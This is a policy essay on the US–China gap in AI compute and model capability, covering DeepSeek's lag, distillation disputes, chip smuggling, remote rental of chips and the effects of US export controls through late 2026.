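The gap in model capability is much smaller than the gap in compute. In January 2025 Amodei thought V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Liang was more pessimistic: according to Zhang Yushuo, Liang put DeepSeek 12 to 18 months behind and hoped to reduce this to three to six. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives six to 18 months for the Chinese industry.

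These judgements come from interested parties, though Liang had little to gain from exaggerating how far behind he was. Comparisons of public models may also understate the American lead. Heim and Huang point out that Chinese companies publish most of what they have, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep some of their best systems private. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026.

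A rough calculation can show whether a twentyfold gap in compute would produce a lag of this length. If DeepSeek improves at the 13.8x a year that Allen cites for algorithms and compute together, the time it needs to make up a factor of 20 is:

log 20 ÷ log 13.8 ≈ 1.14 years, or about 14 months

This falls within Liang's range. If DeepSeek could add no chips and relied only on better algorithms, at 3x a year, the lag would be about 33 months. The calculation assumes that a company uses all its compute to improve models, which is untrue, but it shows how a very large gap in compute can coexist with a modest gap in time. By the same calculation, a lag of only a few months would need some further explanation.

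Part of the explanation may be that DeepSeek had access to better chips than the controls allow. Anthropic, citing US government and media reports, wrote in May 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on advanced American chips banned from sale to China. If so, the model's quality does not show what a Chinese company can do within the rules. DeepSeek has also been adapting its models to Huawei's chips. Huxiu mentions 16,000 Huawei 950-series chips in its summary, but does not make clear whether the 20,000 H-series equivalents include them.

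### Did the crossover point end?

Amodei described a "crossover point", a short period in which several companies could produce good reasoning models. He expected this to "rapidly cease to be true" as companies increased their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could make models at or near the frontier, and that whether the Chinese company stayed there would depend on its supply of chips.

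Amodei's prediction must be about models that are good by the standard of their time, because the access effect means that each year more companies can build a model as good as R1.

By that standard, the crossover had not ended quickly. In May 2026, 16 months after his essay, Anthropic itself wrote that Chinese laboratories were "not far behind" on model intelligence. The group had also grown beyond DeepSeek to include Moonshot AI and Z.AI (also called Zhipu AI), which, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), have challenged American rivals with competitive models at much lower cost.

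Amodei was closer to the truth about the largest models. Liang named OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the leaders, and said his company could not afford to train a model as large as theirs. He told investors that although "Silicon Valley" might talk of reaching the limits of scaling, China was still far from them because it lacked the compute.

There were signs of further strain in November 2026. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month, but people familiar with the matter told reporters it was late. The company instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three to four times its size. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost access to compute abroad. The crossover may therefore be ending, almost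 two years after Amodei said it soon would.

### Distillation

Chinese developers may also have stayed close through distillation, by training their models on the outputs of stronger American ones. Companies routinely distil their own models, as OpenAI did when it made the smaller GPT-4o-mini from GPT-4o. The dispute is about companies that distil a rival's model without permission, and so get much of the benefit of the rival's research without paying for it.

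OpenAI said in January 2025 that it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek had done this. Amodei declined to take a position. In his essay he accepted DeepSeek's account of its training, and he told ChinaTalk the following month that he had not looked closely at the evidence. Allen considered the evidence "quite strong" because DeepSeek's early models often answered that they were ChatGPT when users asked what they were. That evidence is weaker than he suggests, since the web is full of ChatGPT's answers and a model could have learned to say this from them.

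Allen was more interested in what distillation would mean for the industry. He compared it with pharmaceuticals, where a new drug typically takes 10 to 15 years and about $2.4 billion to develop, but a generic manufacturer can copy it for a tiny fraction of that cost. Patents protect the original developer for a time. If AI models are similarly expensive to develop and cheap to copy, but have no comparable protection, the leading companies may struggle to keep an advantage however many chips they own.

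By 2026 Anthropic had made distillation central to its argument. It said Chinese laboratories remained close because they had access to American chips, through smuggling and foreign data centres, and to American models, through "distillation attacks". Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory* lists a 2026 Anthropic report attributing more than 16 million conversations, conducted through over 24,000 false accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic had much better evidence than Amodei had in January 2025, but it was also accusing its competitors of taking its own product.

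The earlier account of V3's cost still holds, because distillation would not reduce the compute needed to process a token. But it could make the training text more instructive, which would help explain why V3 performed as well as it did for the compute DeepSeek used. In that case, some of the benefit that Amodei's comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet attributes to DeepSeek's methods came from OpenAI's work. Evidence about accounts detected in 2026 cannot establish how much distillation, if any, took place in 2024.

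Distillation supports the claim that low cost is not parity, because a company that relies on a stronger model's outputs to train its own will find it hard to overtake that model. But it weakens the reply that American companies can apply every Chinese efficiency gain to more chips, since a leader gains little from learning to copy models that are behind its own. Distillation also weakens the case for chip controls, which depends on the link between compute and capability, because it lets a developer with a twentieth of the compute follow more closely than its chips alone would allow.

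Anthropic answers that distillation still requires a minimum amount of compute, so tighter chip controls would hinder it too. The delay at Z.AI offers some early evidence of how much distillation matters. One of the people who spoke to reporters attributed the delay partly to American companies' better safeguards against distillation. However, a new US rule on access to chips abroad took effect on 19 November, and the same person expected it to delay the model further, possibly beyond the first quarter of 2027. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be difficult to tell whether the safeguards or the chip rule was responsible.

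## Does the compute gap justify tighter controls?

Amodei, Allen, and Heim and Huang all called for tighter controls in early 2025, but they expected different results. Amodei hoped the controls would keep China from building the most powerful AI, at least for a time. Heim and Huang expected them to delay capabilities that would spread anyway. Allen thought even very strict controls were unlikely to preserve a lead of more than a year or two.

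### The three policy cases

Amodei expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, which several American companies would have. If China also got the chips, the world would be "bipolar", with both countries running AI that causes very rapid advances in science and technology. He did not expect the balance to last, because China could direct more talent and capital to military uses. If China did not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar" for a time, and the temporary lead might become a lasting one because AI can help build better AI. He therefore considered well-enforced controls the most important factor in which of these worlds would result.

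A lead of a few months matters much more if it can become permanent. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls whether it can the fundamental question in the debate. Anthropic thinks AI that builds its own successors could soon give the leader a decisive advantage, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, regards it as another step in normal development. A writer for 404 Media would pick an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one if forced to, but objected that "those aren't really the only choices available to us".

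Heim and Huang made a more limited case. Their most specific request was that Washington deal with the H20, a chip that China could still buy and that runs trained models well. They expected controls to matter most for uses that require a lot of computing power to run models, such as mass surveillance, and much less for anything one user can do with one copy of a model. Because controls only gain time, Heim and Huang wanted governments to use it to set up institutions that assess AI risks and to build defences against harmful uses.

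Allen's report for CSIS set two conditions for the controls to succeed. The United States must prevent large-scale chip smuggling, and it must keep Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC from offering a real alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. He called both exceedingly difficult. He thought the worst policy was aggressive rules with large loopholes and weak enforcement, which has nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and none of the benefits. He thought this fairly described much of what Washington had done so far.

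### Could Huawei replace Nvidia?

Amodei wrote in January 2025 that Chinese chips would not compete with American ones any time soon. Allen was less sure, because his sources told him that SMIC aimed to process 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 on its most advanced production line. A wafer is the silicon disc from which a manufacturer cuts individual dies, and Huawei's Ascend 910C chip combines two of them. CSIS estimated that each wafer holds about 80 dies, that 20% of them work fully, and that 75% of the assembled chips survive packaging:

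50,000 wafers × 80 dies × 20% = 800,000 working dies a month

800,000 ÷ 2 dies per chip × 75% = 300,000 chips a month

That would be 3.6 million chips a year. Each performs about 60% as well as an H100 at running trained models, so together they would match about 2.2 million H100s at that task.

This is an upper limit, since it assumes SMIC makes nothing else on the line. Huawei also needs the line for its phones and laptops, and SMIC has other customers. Each chip needs high-bandwidth memory too, and Huawei had stockpiled only about a year's supply. The Financial Times reported that 40% of the dies worked, which would double the estimate, but Allen's sources said that figure was wrong. Huawei also had more than 2 million dies that TSMC had made for its shell companies, enough for about 750,000 finished chips after packaging losses.

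SMIC's expansion shows how hard Allen's second condition is to meet. The company had enough lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers, but lacked American tools for other steps. According to CSIS's sources, it got those tools from Chinese firms that had bought them legally after telling the sellers they would make only less advanced chips.

Later estimates put Huawei's output far below Nvidia's. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, added that American designers' chips were also more numerous, "likely by two orders of magnitude". Multiplying those figures implies a gap of about 400 times in yearly production. Five months later, Anthropic cited an analysis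 that put Huawei's 2026 output at 4% of Nvidia's, measured by total processing performance. That is a gap of 25 times, and Huawei's share was expected to fall to 2% of Nvidia's in 2027.

The two estimates cover different years and companies, but a sixteenfold difference is large. Neither is a count of finished chips, and the 4% comes from the two companies' product roadmaps. Both estimates support Amodei's judgement that Huawei could not soon replace Nvidia. They do not show that China lacks "millions of chips", because 4% of Nvidia's output could still be a large number of weaker chips. Allen expected Huawei to have millions of Ascends by early 2027, but thought they were much worse than Nvidia's chips for training.

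### Smuggling and rented chips

Amodei argued that China could smuggle tens of thousands of chips but not millions. He wrote that a trade worth $1 billion can be hidden, but "it's hard to hide $100B or even $10B". Early reports were consistent with this. In mid-2024 The Information spoke to participants in eight smuggling networks that had each completed deals worth more than $100 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which polices such trade worldwide, had fewer than 600 employees.

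Later cases were much larger. Anthropic noted in May 2026 that federal prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. In December, *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 to 1 million chips.

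Nanos and colleagues draw their public evidence from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. A server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. The discrepancy alone does not prove smuggling, since the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But the average price of servers arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia was $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical only of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues put the trade visible in public data at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Their larger estimate relies on private sources, and SemiAnalysis sells the underlying data.

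If they are right, the trade has passed the level that Amodei thought would be hard to hide. Analysts did find it in public statistics, but the US government had not stopped it.

Chinese companies also did not need to import chips to use them. US law covered the sale of chips but not renting them remotely from a data centre abroad. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. Heim and Huang had pointed out in January 2025 that DeepSeek could legally use foreign cloud providers. Amodei's essay did not discuss this option, although it bears directly on his question of whether China could get millions of chips.

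### What Washington did

The US tightened its chip export controls in early 2025, then loosened them. Amodei had wanted a ban on the H20, and the Trump administration stopped its sale to China in April 2025, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. In May the administration withdrew a Biden-era framework meant to stop chips reaching China through other countries, and that summer it reversed the H20 ban.

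The Trump administration then went further and allowed sales to China of the H200, a stronger chip than the H100, which China had never been able to buy legally. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over 'crazy' decision* (2026) reported that the government would take a 25% cut. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing rules to permit such sales. Amodei told Bloomberg's editor-in-chief that selling the chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026).

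On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened controls with a new rule that restricts Chinese developers' rental of American chips in overseas data centres. According to Rhodium Group, the rule also requires licences for exports to five countries with a high risk of diversion and limits Chinese chip designers' access to foreign foundries. Companies responded quickly. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related projects on hold. But Nanos and colleagues wrote in December that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

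Enforcement had also been slow. Rhodium Group describes reports that Commerce paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American compute to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the bureau. Commerce did not restrict exports to Megaspeed and six other companies until 23 November. Allen had warned about this kind of enforcement, and the delay makes it hard to judge what strict controls would have achieved.

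### Do controls make China self-reliant?

Huang and others who oppose tighter controls argue that such controls push China to build its own chip industry. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, they write their software for those chips and have little reason to struggle with Huawei's. A ban sends these customers to Huawei, which uses their money and their engineers' help to improve its products. They also argue that Washington loses the leverage it gets from supplying something China needs.

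CSIS provides some support for this argument. Much of Nvidia's advantage comes from CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips, and Huawei's equivalent was so unstable in 2024 that the company's own employees complained. Allen thought DeepSeek was one of the few developers with the skill to help Huawei fix it. By 2026 DeepSeek was adapting its models to Huawei's chips, as we would expect if the argument is right.

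Allen (2025) answered the objection in his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He conceded that American controls had increased China's desire for self-sufficiency. After Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, the Chinese memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, to replacing American technology. But he argued that desire is not enough, and that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington did. China came to dominate solar cells, and its electric-car makers became formidable, although the United States had restricted neither industry. He added that if Washington offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them, and keep funding its own.

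The solar example shows that China can build an industry without controls provoking it, but not that controls have no effect on how fast it does so. YMTC's case is more useful because the company began its campaign before any significant controls applied to it, fearing future ones. Selling chips again would not remove that threat. Anthropic also cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's self-sufficiency.

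The argument about leverage is stronger for rented chips than for sold ones. Washington cannot recall an H200 that a Chinese company has installed, but an American cloud provider can end a rental at any time. Amodei's more general reply, reported by Analytics India Magazine in January 2026, is that tying customers into American supply chains may make sense for network equipment, but AI is too powerful to treat the same way.

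### Lost sales and who gets the chips

Nvidia could lose a lot of revenue, since it earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in its 2025 financial year. The Cairo Review puts the cost of the controls to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, and argues that this expense will leave them less to spend on research.

Allen replied in March 2025 that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it, so a chip that did not go to China went to another buyer, usually an American one. The controls therefore helped American developers as well as hindering Chinese ones. He later made a similar point about ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. Its chief financial officer had said that it forecasts sales from world demand for wafers, wherever they are made.

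The reply holds as long as buyers want more chips than Nvidia can supply. In December 2025 Allen expected five American companies alone to spend more than $450 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which suggests demand was ample. Electricity may be a bigger problem. Chhabra told the same hearing that American regional grids typically keep about 15% spare capacity, against 80–100% in China, and that a lack of power could limit new data centres. If American companies cannot power the chips they already have, sending them more brings less benefit, though it still keeps those chips from China.

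The November rule may directly test Allen's argument, because data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The argument holds if American companies buy them quickly at good prices, and is weaker if the chips stay unsold. It applies only to chips that American companies want, and those Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, such as the H20, are harder to sell elsewhere.

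### Anthropic's interest

Chinese critics, including the state-run Global Times in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), say Amodei's position is commercially motivated. Some Chinese engineers feel a similar distrust. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) quotes the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone and does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

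Anthropic stands to gain from weaker Chinese rivals, but it also gives up some revenue by refusing to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it earns money from every chip it is allowed to sell to China. Allen and Heim sell neither chips nor models. The companies' interests are not evidence of which policy is right.

But the supporters are not entirely independent of one another. The Cairo Review notes that Dustin Moskovitz, an early funder of Anthropic, also founded Open Philanthropy, a major donor to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Former officials of that centre drove the Biden administration's chip controls.

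### What stricter enforcement might achieve

Rhodium Group modelled two policies and compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In the "transactional" scenario, Trump makes a deal with China, and Chinese firms rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, which widens the 2027 gap from 6x to 12x.

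| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Strict controls leave a larger gap than a deal at either level of Chinese production. But this comparison assumes that American policy does not affect Chinese production, which Huang disputes. If he is right that production would grow quickly under strict controls and slowly under a deal, the 2030 gap is 5x under both policies. On Rhodium's figures, the self-reliance objection could cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030, but it would not make them worse than a deal, and strict controls would still have given the United States a larger gap in 2027. Someone who expects the decisive advances before 2030 therefore has good reason to prefer strict controls even if Huang is right about China.

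Both scenarios require Washington to stop smuggling and unregulated remote access, which is optimistic. Rhodium thinks a muddled outcome between the two is more likely, because Trump may fear Chinese retaliation and his advisers disagree.

Anthropic wants a lead in model capability of 12 to 24 months by 2028. At the 13.8x yearly improvement Allen cited, a 12x gap in compute corresponds to about 11 months and a 17x gap to about 13. A 24-month lead would require a gap of about 190x. This conversion is rough because it uses a growth rate from early 2025, and it would understate the lead if controls slowed China's growth. The gap between individual companies can also be wider than the national one. Still, the estimate suggests that chip controls alone would barely reach the bottom of Anthropic's range, which may be why Anthropic also wants action against distillation. It also fits Allen's view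 that a lead of more than a year or two is unrealistic.

### Would a larger lead be safer?

Some critics fear that controls will work too well. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to a decisive advance with chips made there. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) writes that China could see an overwhelming American lead as "a closing window". He also asks what a lead in AI means, since one country may have the best model while the other has more robots and factories.

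Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that he still worried about a race in which the United States and China were equally matched. Anthropic's May 2026 paper explains that a close race pressures companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. Both sides of this dispute think a race is dangerous, but they disagree about whether a large gap would calm it or provoke China. Neither has direct evidence of how Beijing would respond.

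In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was improving too quickly for safety research to keep up, largely because it had begun to help build its successors. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democracies coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. As Bauschard summarises the argument, companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. This gave Amodei a new use for the lead, since a larger one would allow more time for safety work.

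The essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. China's commerce ministry called it evidence that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, saw a contradiction in asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back.

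In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. That threat works only if China can avoid throttling by agreeing. Controls that stay in place regardless of what China does may lengthen the American lead, but they give China no reason to slow down.

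Amodei (2026) still supported both aims in November, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the United States should seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He also welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. These steps suggest that limited cooperation is possible while controls are in force, but an agreement to slow AI development would require far more from China.
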